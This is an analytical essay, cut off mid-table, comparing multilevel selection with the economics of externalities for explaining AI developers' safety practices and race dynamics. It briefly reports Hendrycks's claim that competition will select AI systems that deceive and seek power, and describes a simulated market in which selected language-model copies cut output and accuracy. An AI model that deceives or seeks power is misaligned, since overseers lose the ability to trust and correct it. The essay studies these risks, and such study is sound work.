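# Does multilevel selection add anything to the economics of externalities and public goods in explaining AI developers' safety practices?

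## Two ways to describe competition among AI developers

Organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train advanced AI models and compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. A safety practice is a recurring way of working that lowers the risk from AI but takes time and money, such as testing a model before release. It may therefore put a developer behind a rival that skips it. Economists usually describe this situation in terms of externalities and public goods. Evolutionary biologists have another framework, multilevel selection, in which selection acts at the same time among the members of groups and among the groups themselves. They developed it to explain why animals help each other even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and in recent years a few writers have applied it to AI. It is not obvious that multilevel selection explains anything here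 that the economic concepts cannot.

A developer might finish a model just as a rival announces a comparable product, while its own testing team asks for eight more weeks because the model did something in trials that the team cannot explain. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, developers tend to answer such announcements with releases of their own and often cut short the safety evaluations they had planned. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the forecast that firms will likely release models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. These are judgements about the industry, not counts of hurried releases.

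### Externalities and public goods

In the economist's account, a decision-maker weighs costs against benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a release by eight weeks for extra tests would cost the developer $200 million in sales. The tests would cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 5% to 1%, avoiding $400 million of expected damage. But the developer would bear only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, so waiting would save it only $40 million. That is less than the lost sales, so it releases now. The other $360 million is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and does not affect what the actor pays or earns.

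*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may value safety and still believe that moving slowly would put them at a disadvantage. Their expectations about rivals are then enough to make them release earlier and evaluate less thoroughly. The same work adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the result. In the invented case, if courts made the developer pay 60% of the damage, the value of waiting would rise to $240 million and the developer would wait.

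A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. Testing can also produce public goods. If it prevents an "AI Three Mile Island" (the expert survey's comparison with the 1979 American nuclear accident), the whole industry escapes the backlash, including developers who tested nothing. Each developer would like the others to pay for the testing (the free-rider problem), and one that would gladly pay its share may hold back because it cannot be sure the others will pay theirs (the assurance problem). Economists class both as collective action problems, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

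Baltzly (2024) argues in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities* that externalities and public goods are distinct, though many people treat them as one thing. The economist David Friedman, for example, calls them "different ways of describing the same problems". Baltzly offers a counterexample in each direction. In the first, three neighbours live on a private, gated road, and one pays another to pave it. The third gets a smooth road for nothing, which is an externality, but the road is not a public good because the gate keeps everybody else out. In the second, a pilot offers to spray a village of a hundred households for mosquitoes for $10,000. If sixty households split the bill, the other forty receive an externality. If the mayor instead taxes every household $100, the spraying is still a public good, but there is no externality because every household is part of the transaction.

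The road is the better example, because a defender of Friedman could reply to the second that each household's $100 still helps ninety-nine neighbours, which is presumably why the mayor needed a tax. But one sound counterexample is enough, and the same difference applies to AI. A hurried release that harms the patients of a single hospital imposes an externality on them without affecting any public good. The expert survey records a suggestion that developers form a mutual insurance company, police each other through it and share safety research. If every developer joined, that research could still be a public good among them, with no developer outside the deal. The harm to the hospital's patients would remain an externality because they would not be part of the deal.

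### Selection, with and without levels

Selection does not require anyone to weigh costs. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) calls variation, retention and differential fitness. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Retention, more often called heredity, does not require anything like birth, so a habit passed on through a handbook, a new hire or imitation qualifies.

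Suppose a developer's release teams differ in how long they test, and each team tests its next model for about as long as its last. If the teams that test for less time get more of the budget and recruits, short testing spreads through the company, even if everyone there would prefer longer testing.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale simulation of this kind of process. Twenty copies of one language model worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. When a copy went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or piece of a word) of output cost one unit. Average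 output started at 309 tokens, so a typical copy lost about 209 units a round and used up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. Over the 25 rounds, average output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a second market, which fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. When copies were removed at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across ten runs to be statistically significant. This result makes it harder to attribute the collapse in the first market to a bias in the rewording.

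Nobody told the copies the payment rule, and they had no memory, so none of them could have cut corners on purpose. The result clearly shows that selection can produce corner-cutting without any calculation by the copies. It is less clear that this poses a problem for economics, because anyone who knew that these models need to write out their working to get sums right could have predicted the direction of the result from the payment rule alone.

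The experiment also has only one level of selection, because copies compete but no groups of copies grow or fail. Multilevel selection covers competition both within and between groups, and the two can favor opposite practices. Inside a developer, teams that test briefly may win resources from teams that test at length. This is within-group (here, within-developer) selection. Meanwhile, developers with more careful teams may keep their customers' trust and outgrow the others, which is between-group (between-developer) selection. Whether longer testing becomes more or less common in the industry depends on the sum of the two effects.

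### The Price equation

The usual way to write that sum comes from George Price, whose work William Hamilton developed in the 1970s. Number the developers and let *i* stand for any one of them. Four quantities are enough:

- $q_i$ is developer *i*'s share of all the industry's model releases, a measure of its size.
- $p_i$ is the share of its releases that get the full testing, and $\bar p$ is the industry average, $\sum q_i p_i$.
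- $w_i$ is its growth relative to the industry average, so that its share in the next period is $q_i w_i$. A value of 1 means it kept pace.
- $\Delta p_i$ is the change in $p_i$ from one period to the next.

The industry average in the next period is $\sum q_i w_i (p_i + \Delta p_i)$. Subtract the old average, and the difference falls into two sums, $\sum q_i (w_i - 1)p_i$ and $\sum q_i w_i \Delta p_i$. Because the average of *w* is 1, the first sum is the covariance of growth and testing. The result is the form that Steven Frank gives in *The Price equation program* (2018):

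$$\Delta \bar p = \operatorname{Cov}(w, p) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta p)$$

The between-developer term, Cov(*w*, *p*), is positive when developers that test more also grow more, and negative when they grow less. E is an average weighted by size, so E(*w*Δ*p*) is the average change inside developers, with faster-growing developers counting for more. If all developers test equally, the between-developer term is zero however much their growth differs. Between-group selection therefore requires developers to differ in how much they test, though chance differences are enough. For a costly practice that declines inside developers to spread through the industry, the first term must also outweigh the negative second term. That usually requires assortment above the level of chance, where assortment is the degree to which those who bear a cost for others share a group with others who do the same.

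The second term includes every change inside a developer, whatever the cause. If the chief executive orders full testing for all models, $p_i$ rises even though no team has outcompeted another. Frank's earlier paper, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), shows how to separate selection from other causes by applying the equation again within each group, which splits $\Delta p_i$ into selection among the members and any remaining change. The first term has a similar weakness. Careful developers might grow faster only because they have richer backers, and the covariance would then be positive even though testing had contributed nothing to their growth. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) makes the general point that the terms alone do not show the level at which the causes operate.

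*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* models people who choose whether to pay into a common pot, with groups growing in proportion to their average payoff relative to the rest of the population. If *w* is based on payoffs in this way, both terms of the equation depend on figures an economist would already have.

Biologists measure change in two ways, by counting members or by counting groups. For AI developers, the first count shows whether full testing has become more common across all releases, and the second shows whether there are more careful developers. A careful developer that doubles in size raises the first count as much as one that splits into two careful developers, each as large as the original, but only the split raises the second. Such a split, or fission, happens when staff leave to found a new developer. Gardner (2015) argues in *The genetical theory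 of multilevel selection* that a proper genetic treatment removes the distinction between the two counts. Martins and Nomura still find it useful for specifying what is changing, and keeping it seems safer for companies, since they have no genes.

### Who applied selection to AI, and to what

Analysts can apply the equation again within each group to get any number of levels, so they have to choose which ones to use. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré 2025) lists employees within teams, teams within divisions, divisions within corporations, and corporations within an industry and its regulators. For AI safety practices, three levels seem plausible, which are the practices and the teams that carry them inside one developer, the developers themselves, and whole industries or states, which also race one another. Higher levels have fewer units. The handful of leading developers is a small population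 in which to find a statistical tendency, and two or three rival states are barely a population.

The writers who first applied the language of selection to AI mostly had other units in mind. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, claims that competition among corporations and militaries will select AI systems that deceive, seek power and put their own spread first. In his account, the AI systems evolve, and the firms are mainly the environment that selects among them. He writes that some developers will be tempted to take shortcuts on safety for a competitive edge, as in the testing case. He treats group selection only briefly, and expects it to make AI systems kind to each other and vicious towards outsiders, including humans.

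In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of his own book, Rönn (2024) applies variation, selection and retention directly to companies and countries. He coins the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour with widespread bad consequences, and counts the race towards superintelligence among the results. He also gives "coordination problems" and "the tragedy of the commons" as other names for the same phenomenon and explains the harm as what economists call externalities, so by his own account much of the difference between the evolutionary and economic descriptions is one of emphasis.

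Of the three, only Harré writes down a multilevel Price equation. It has a term for selection between groups, separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents within them, and further terms for the interaction between people and AI agents. He claims that rules such as monitoring and graduated penalties can align members' interests with the group's. His cases are trading firms, Amazon's shift scheduling and the body that manages internet domain names, so the equation describes organisations that use or govern technology and has not yet been applied to data on those that build advanced AI.

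The sharpest published criticism of Hendrycks is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions easy to meet. They argue that a process resembles natural selection in the wild less when people direct it with more foresight, and when competitors copy more from each other, which tangles lines of descent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer a related criticism of their own warnings by appealing to precaution. That exchange is about AI systems evolving out of control, but Boudry and Friederich's two objections apply at least as strongly to developers, which have boards and strategies and watch each other closely.

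### What would count as adding something

Biologists have had a similar argument over whether group selection differs from kin selection, the spread of helpful behaviour through aid to relatives who carry the same genes. *Price's equation made clear* argues that the two are ways of thinking about one process and that decades of dispute were largely about nothing. Martins and Nomura disagree, arguing that one model may translate into another and still differ from it in its predictions or causal explanation. They reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 took a position on equivalence. Twelve affirmed it without qualification, three rejected it, and the other 53 treated it as dependent on the case or as only formal. One author classified all the studies, so the exact split deserves little weight, but unqualified answers were clearly in the minority.

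There are three positions on whether multilevel selection helps explain AI developers' safety practices. On the relabelling view, talk of levels only restates externalities and collective action problems. On the added-dynamics view, which developers survive, how they split and how their practices are inherited yield predictions about safety that payoffs alone do not. On the firm-selection view, which draws on the evolutionary economics of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, practices do spread through the success of firms and through imitation, but this can be explained with a single population of firms, without levels.

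Multilevel selection adds something to the economics of externalities and public goods if it gives a different prediction, a different explanation that someone could check, or a different remedy. A new name does not count, nor does an equation that any set of figures would satisfy. For a different prediction, suppose two industries have the same payoffs, but new developers in one keep the testing habits of the company their founders left, while those in the other start from scratch. If full testing lasts in the first and dies out in the second, inheritance explains a difference that payoffs do not. Explanations can also differ when the industry average looks the same, since full testing may become rarer because careful developers shrank or because every developer cut back. A different remedy might be a rule about what a spin-off must take with it, where an economist would have proposed only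 liability or a tax. An economist can always add survival and inheritance to a payoff model afterwards, but this supports the view that multilevel selection merely relabels the economics only if externalities and public goods gave a reason to include them in the first place.

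## What economics already says about racing and safety

Most products are reasonably safe even though their makers want to make money. The usual economic explanation is that customers pay less for a product they believe to be dangerous, courts make its maker compensate the people it injures, and regulators can fine the maker or keep the product off the market. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that these incentives also apply to AI companies but are weaker than for other companies, and that competition weakens them further.

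### Why the usual incentives are weak

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and few can judge a neural network any better than an airline passenger can judge the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Companies can misjudge their own systems too. Courts can take no more than a company owns, so a company that considers only its finances has no more to lose from a disaster whose damage is a thousand times the company's worth than from one that would just bankrupt it. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

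Seven years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described much the same problems as market failures in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. One example is AI-generated sexual imagery of people who never consented to it. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer's costs don't include. The report is less certain about liability. Victims can sue under existing law, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user.

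Competition gives developers a further reason not to delay a release. In the earlier example of the eight-week delay, much of the $200 million in lost sales would go to the rival that released first. If both developers waited, neither would take sales from the other, so the delay would cost each less. But each does better by releasing while the other waits. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom. One company cuts its spending on safety to get ahead, the others cut theirs to catch up, and all of them end up roughly where they would have been anyway, with riskier products.

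Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but they do not behave like this. They argue that this is because regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They restrict the argument to industries where arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledge that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. So the argument shows what would happen if AI were such an industry, but does not establish whether it is.

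### When cooperation is rational

Askell and colleagues put the problem in a small table of payoffs. Each of two companies either develops carefully or hurries. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone hurries, and *d* if both hurry. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

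Five things therefore help cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain from care (*a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse result when everyone hurries (a lower *d*).

If *a* to *d* have the invented payoffs 10, 0, 8 and 4, a company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. A fine of 2 for hurrying would lower *c* to 6 and *d* to 2, and the company would then need to be only more than one-third sure. But if *c* were 12 and there were no fine, each company would do better to hurry even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. The table therefore describes an assurance problem when *c* is 8 and a free-rider problem when *c* is 12, and the two call for different amounts of outside help.

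The paper acknowledges that the table is crude, because companies can take varying degrees of care, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. It also predicts that cooperation will be easier when companies interact repeatedly, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government telling them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms risk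 a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Their pacing rule specifies what each firm does in every position. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it, and once there they advance together at rate *g*. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to risk along the way.

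Whether firms would follow this rule depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. There are two cutoffs:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone) and lasting joint restraint is not.
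- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The two cutoffs are the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down together with its rival and by slowing down alone. Racing raises capability faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace. Both firms prefer racing if the hazard is below this level. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps racing, so slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above that higher level. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can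 bring that about by slowing down alone. A leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up.

In the middle range, two industries with identical payoffs can behave differently because firms in one expect restraint and firms in the other expect a race. Economists therefore already have one explanation for why equal payoffs might lead to unequal safety, and anyone who attributes such a difference to something else, such as multilevel selection, has to rule out expectations first.

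Expectations can hold firms back only if rivals find out about cheating. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before the rival responds. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low and survives at any delay if it is high. In the middle range (strictly, where the hazard also has a ceiling below the upper cutoff), pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

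In this model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Harm to others that leaves the firms in business, such as the harm to victims of fake sexual imagery, would therefore not slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any human cognitive task, a greater catastrophe does not deter the players. The catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Greater harm even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting to lose by it.

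The difference arises because Fudenberg and Koh's leader lowers the risk by pausing, at least until its rival catches up, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival will go ahead anyway and that the loser gets almost nothing. A player that waits in Tan's model therefore risks the same disaster and gives up the prize as well. AI developers have so far released a succession of models and watched one another's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. Tan's model would fit a final step after which nobody could catch up.

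### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify these pressures. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves its odds. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while developers under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

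Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) before a developer accepted it. With *N* developers, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of what the industry has at stake, and a number κ for how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, the required reduction is $Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$. It has three parts, which can be worked out for two levels of danger:

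| Part of the required reduction | Formula | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | $r$ | 0.25% a month | 0.25% a month |
| Hazard externality | $(N-1)r$ | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ | 7.5% | about 1.0% |
| Total | | 8.3% | 1.7% |

Discounting means that money is worth less the later it arrives, and it would apply even under a common rule. The hazard externality arises because a developer that speeds up counts the danger to its own stake but ignores the danger to the other two developers' stakes. To justify slowing down, it would therefore need three times the reduction in hazard that the three would need if they decided together. The contest part arises because a month's head start raises a developer's odds of winning and lowers its rivals' odds.

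Gan inferred the strength of the contest, which looks overwhelming in the first column, rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the contest's strength to explain whatever part of that share discounting and the hazard externality could not. His estimate would therefore include the effect of any other reason developers have to hurry, such as national rivalry or a belief that they are safer than their competitors. The 75% risk is also a judgement, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

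The share of the gap attributed to the contest also depends on which force is removed first. With a 75% risk, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. With a 25% risk, the figures are 69% and 20%. The two forces multiply each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to any private gain from speed. With a 75% risk, developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research without the contest and 3.1% without the hazard externality, both far below half.

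Gan uses the word "externality" only for the hazard. But a head start lowers rivals' chances of winning, so the contest part is an externality too. Everything in the table except discounting is a loss that one developer imposes on the others. None of these losses includes harm to the public, which Gan leaves out of the payoffs.

In this model, requiring more safety research reduces the risk much less when developers remain free to speed up. If every developer had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the developers would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. If only one developer slowed to the speed of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only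 to 57%.

### Does another competitor make the race worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of how racing affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this goes well equals that team's safety level. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

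If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) as long as μ is less than *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams also increase the danger when every capability is public.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because adding teams can then lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the formula gives a 56% chance of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. With a μ of 6, the chance falls from about 2% for two teams to 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

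In Gan's model, the required reduction in hazard rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Each new developer in this model brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers a fixed pool of resources, and finds that dividing it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. So more developers can make safety worse even when they don't add to the industry's resources.

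They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to be worth less than nothing to them. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The same account suggests that if a firm could credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors would slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is large relative to their other stakes. If the prize is small, they speed up.

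In all three models, more competitors generally mean more danger. But the models share the assumptions that firms gain by being first and can move faster by cutting back on safety, so their agreement does not count as three independent pieces of evidence that the AI industry works this way.

### Which safety practices should last

Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) show in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition need not crowd out ethical behaviour by suppliers who care about consequences. An earlier version, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), gives "If I don't do it, someone else will" as the suspected excuse for behaving unethically. In their model, a firm chooses its price and how much to spend on a moral action. Baland (2026) explains that the firm has two reasons to spend: its own values and the higher price that ethically minded customers will pay.

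To take an invented example, suppose a safety check costs $1 per customer, customers will pay 70 cents more for a checked product, and the firm values doing the right thing at 40 cents. The check is worthwhile whether the firm normally makes $2 or $20 per customer, so lower profits don't change its decision. But Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical suppliers and not-for-profits. If customers will pay only 10 cents more and the firm values the check at $1, the other 90 cents comes out of its margin. Once competition pushes the margin below 90 cents, the firm can no longer afford the check. An AI developer is in this position if its founders' worries about AI lead it to test far more than its customers will pay for.

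The general result transfers poorly to AI. Baland points out that it requires customers to observe the moral action perfectly, and Askell and colleagues doubt that AI companies' customers can. It also requires prices to adjust. In related work, Tirole and Dewatripont find that more competition makes unethical behaviour more likely when suppliers' fees are fixed. When the market sets the fees, less competition also raises them, which increases the gain from misbehaving and cancels out the first effect. A race for a prize seems closer to the fixed-fee case, since the prize in Gan's model stays the same size when another developer joins.

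Economics therefore predicts that a safety practice will last if someone who can see it also rewards it. Tests that make a model reliable for a bank or a hospital should survive because the buyer will pay for them. Records that help a company defend itself in court should survive where courts hold developers liable, and practices that lower an insurance premium should survive where insurers can assess them and cover the damage. The vulnerable practices are those that protect strangers from rare or untraceable harm, such as looking for failures no customer has noticed or holding back a model because of an internal doubt. A developer may keep these up if its owners will pay for them or its rivals visibly do the same.

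Experience in other industries loosely fits this. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of self-regulation in the United States: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. People who study such schemes generally consider the nuclear one more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties, but two schemes in very different industries are not enough evidence to settle the matter.

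The prediction also implies that if customers stop paying for a practice, or a court ruling removes the liability that motivated it, developers should drop it about as soon as they notice, however long they have followed it. The exception is a practice that each developer keeps up because it expects the others to.

### Who the players are and what they want

These models take the set of players as given. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and only a disaster can end either firm's profits. Gan and Armstrong and colleagues vary the number of competitors between calculations, but no competitor enters, fails or splits during a race. The players in all these models are rational and work out their best response, whereas in evolutionary race models developers copy whichever strategy is doing best.

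The players' aims are fixed as well. Fudenberg and Koh's firms seek profit throughout, and Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same constant level of enmity. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because other motives usually favour safety, and they warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption true.

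All of this is reasonable in a model of what existing firms will do over a year or two, but economics doesn't require it, since economists have other models in which firms enter markets and go bankrupt. If a group of safety researchers left one of Gan's developers to found another, the only change in his model would be that *N* went from three to four. The new developer would have the same goals as the other three and spend the same share of its computing power on safety, regardless of why its founders left.

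## The case that levels of selection only rename externalities

Someone who holds the relabelling view can accept that careful teams lose ground inside every developer while careful developers gain ground in the industry. What they deny is that anyone needs levels of selection to predict this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Careful teams become more common only if they grow faster, on average, than careless ones.
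2. A team's growth depends on what its own care costs it and on what it gains from other teams' care. That gain is an externality, or a share of a public good.
3. Dividing the teams among developers matters only because it determines which teams receive those gains, and economists already study how people end up in one group or another.

If all this is true, the within-developer and between-developer terms are just two subtotals of figures an economist already has. Provided that teams keep their habits, it is almost true by definition that careful teams must outgrow careless ones to spread. The other claims need more support.

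### Haldane's altruists and the public goods game

In 1932 the biologist J.B.S. Haldane modelled behaviour that he called "socially valuable but individually disadvantageous". Each of the *N* members of a group either helps or does not. A helper loses *c* and produces a benefit *b*, of which every member, including the helper, gets *b*/*N*. If a share *x* of the group helps, each helper gets *bx* − *c* and everybody else gets *bx*. The economist Theodore Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, points out that these are the payoffs of the linear public goods game, which experimental economists use to study whether people will pay into a common pot.

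Suppose a developer has 100 teams. Full testing costs a team $100,000 and wins the developer $1 million of extra business, which it divides equally among the teams. A team that tests gets back only $10,000 of the money it brings in, so testing leaves it $90,000 worse off. But if all 100 teams test, each receives $1 million for its $100,000. The game is a dilemma of this kind whenever

$$\frac{b}{N} < c < b$$

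The $990,000 that goes to the other 99 teams is the externality. (Benefits that leave the developer altogether, such as a lower risk to the public, would not help any of its teams to grow.)

Economists usually let the players choose, whereas in the evolutionary version each team keeps its type and the type with the higher payoff multiplies faster. Within a single developer, hardly any teams end up testing in either version, so the choice of vocabulary does not yet change the prediction.

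### Why groups alone do not help

Bergstrom proves that adding competition between developers to this account is not enough to sustain cooperation if chance decides who works with whom. He calls this result the Iron Rule of Selfishness.

The proof uses a haystack model, so called because the first one concerned mice living in haystacks. Applied to AI, teams would group at random into developers. Each team would then multiply at a rate that depends on its own type and the types of the other teams in the same developer. At the end of the period, all the developers would break up and the teams would regroup at random.

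1. Let *p*(*M*) be the probability that *M* of a team's colleagues are careful. Because grouping is random, this probability is the same for a careful team and a careless one.
2. Let *C*(*M*) be the number of descendants a careful team leaves when it has *M* careful colleagues, and *D*(*M*) the number a careless team leaves. In a dilemma, *C*(*M*) is smaller than *D*(*M*) for every *M*.
3. The average careful team therefore leaves more or fewer descendants than the average careless team by

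$$\sum_M p(M)\,[C(M) - D(M)]$$

4. Every bracket is negative and no probability is, so the sum is negative. Careful teams make up a smaller share each time the developers re-form, and eventually they all but disappear.

In millions of dollars, every bracket in the testing example equals *b*/*N* − *c*, or 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09. The number of careful colleagues a team has doesn't change this, because a careless team in the same place would have gained just as much from them.

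By chance, some developers have more careful teams than others, and these developers grow faster. But this gives careful teams an average advantage of only *b*/*N*, which is the share of its own benefit that a team gets back anyway. Random grouping therefore makes the between-developer term positive, but never large enough for care to spread.

The rule leaves two ways for care to survive. Either the game is not really a dilemma, or the grouping is not random.

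John Maynard Smith's 1964 model of mice in haystacks, which Bergstrom describes as the first formal model of group selection, belongs to the first kind. Two mice settle each haystack. If one is timid and the other aggressive, the aggressive mouse's descendants eliminate the timid mouse's. A haystack settled by two timid mice produces 1 + *K* times as many mice as any other. When *K* is below 1, the aggressive type takes over, as the Iron Rule requires. When *K* is above 1, timid mice spread once they make up more than 1/*K* of the population. But in that case a mouse with a timid partner does better by being timid too, which makes this an assurance problem like the milder case in Askell and colleagues' table of payoffs. Someone who thinks levels of selection only rename externalities can fairly say that the payoffs explain why timid mice spread, although the payoffs take this form only because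 each haystack's residents stay together for several generations.

If the developer had five teams instead of 100, a team that spent $100,000 on testing would get back $200,000. Teams that didn't test would still do better, because they would receive the same $200,000 without spending anything. The biologist David Sloan Wilson called helping in this situation "weak altruism", while another biologist, Alan Grafen, thought it was only "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful". Bergstrom mostly sides with Grafen when groups are short-lived, because helpers then spread if they gain in absolute terms, even while they fall behind others in their own group. This requires many groups. In an industry with only one developer, the teams that didn't test would still take over.

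### What the group coefficient measures

Biologists often look for group selection in field data with a method called contextual analysis. They run a regression of each individual's success on its own trait and on the average trait of its group:

$$w = \text{constant} + c_1 x + c_2 X$$

For the teams, let *x* be 1 if a team is careful and 0 if not, and let *X* be the careful share of its developer's teams. If a payoff of $1 million lets a team double in size, growth is 1 − 0.1*x* + *X*. The coefficient on a team's own trait, −0.1, is the private cost of care. The group coefficient, 1, is the benefit that one careful team produces for its developer, 99% of which goes to other teams. A biologist would report this as a group effect, and an economist would report it as an externality. *Is there such a thing as "group selection" in the contextual analysis framework?* reaches a similar conclusion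 in the philosophy of biology, arguing that contextual analysis separates two aspects of how individuals relate to their environment, not two levels of selection.

The translation also works when the externality is negative. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and gives more of it to the teams that release faster than their colleagues. Every team that speeds up takes money from the others, but the developer as a whole grows no faster. Biologists call this soft selection. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) uses it, together with the case of a trait that affects only its bearer, to show that contextual analysis and the Price equation can disagree about whether group selection is happening at all:

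| Case | Externality on colleagues | Group coefficient | Between-developer term |
|---|---|---|---|
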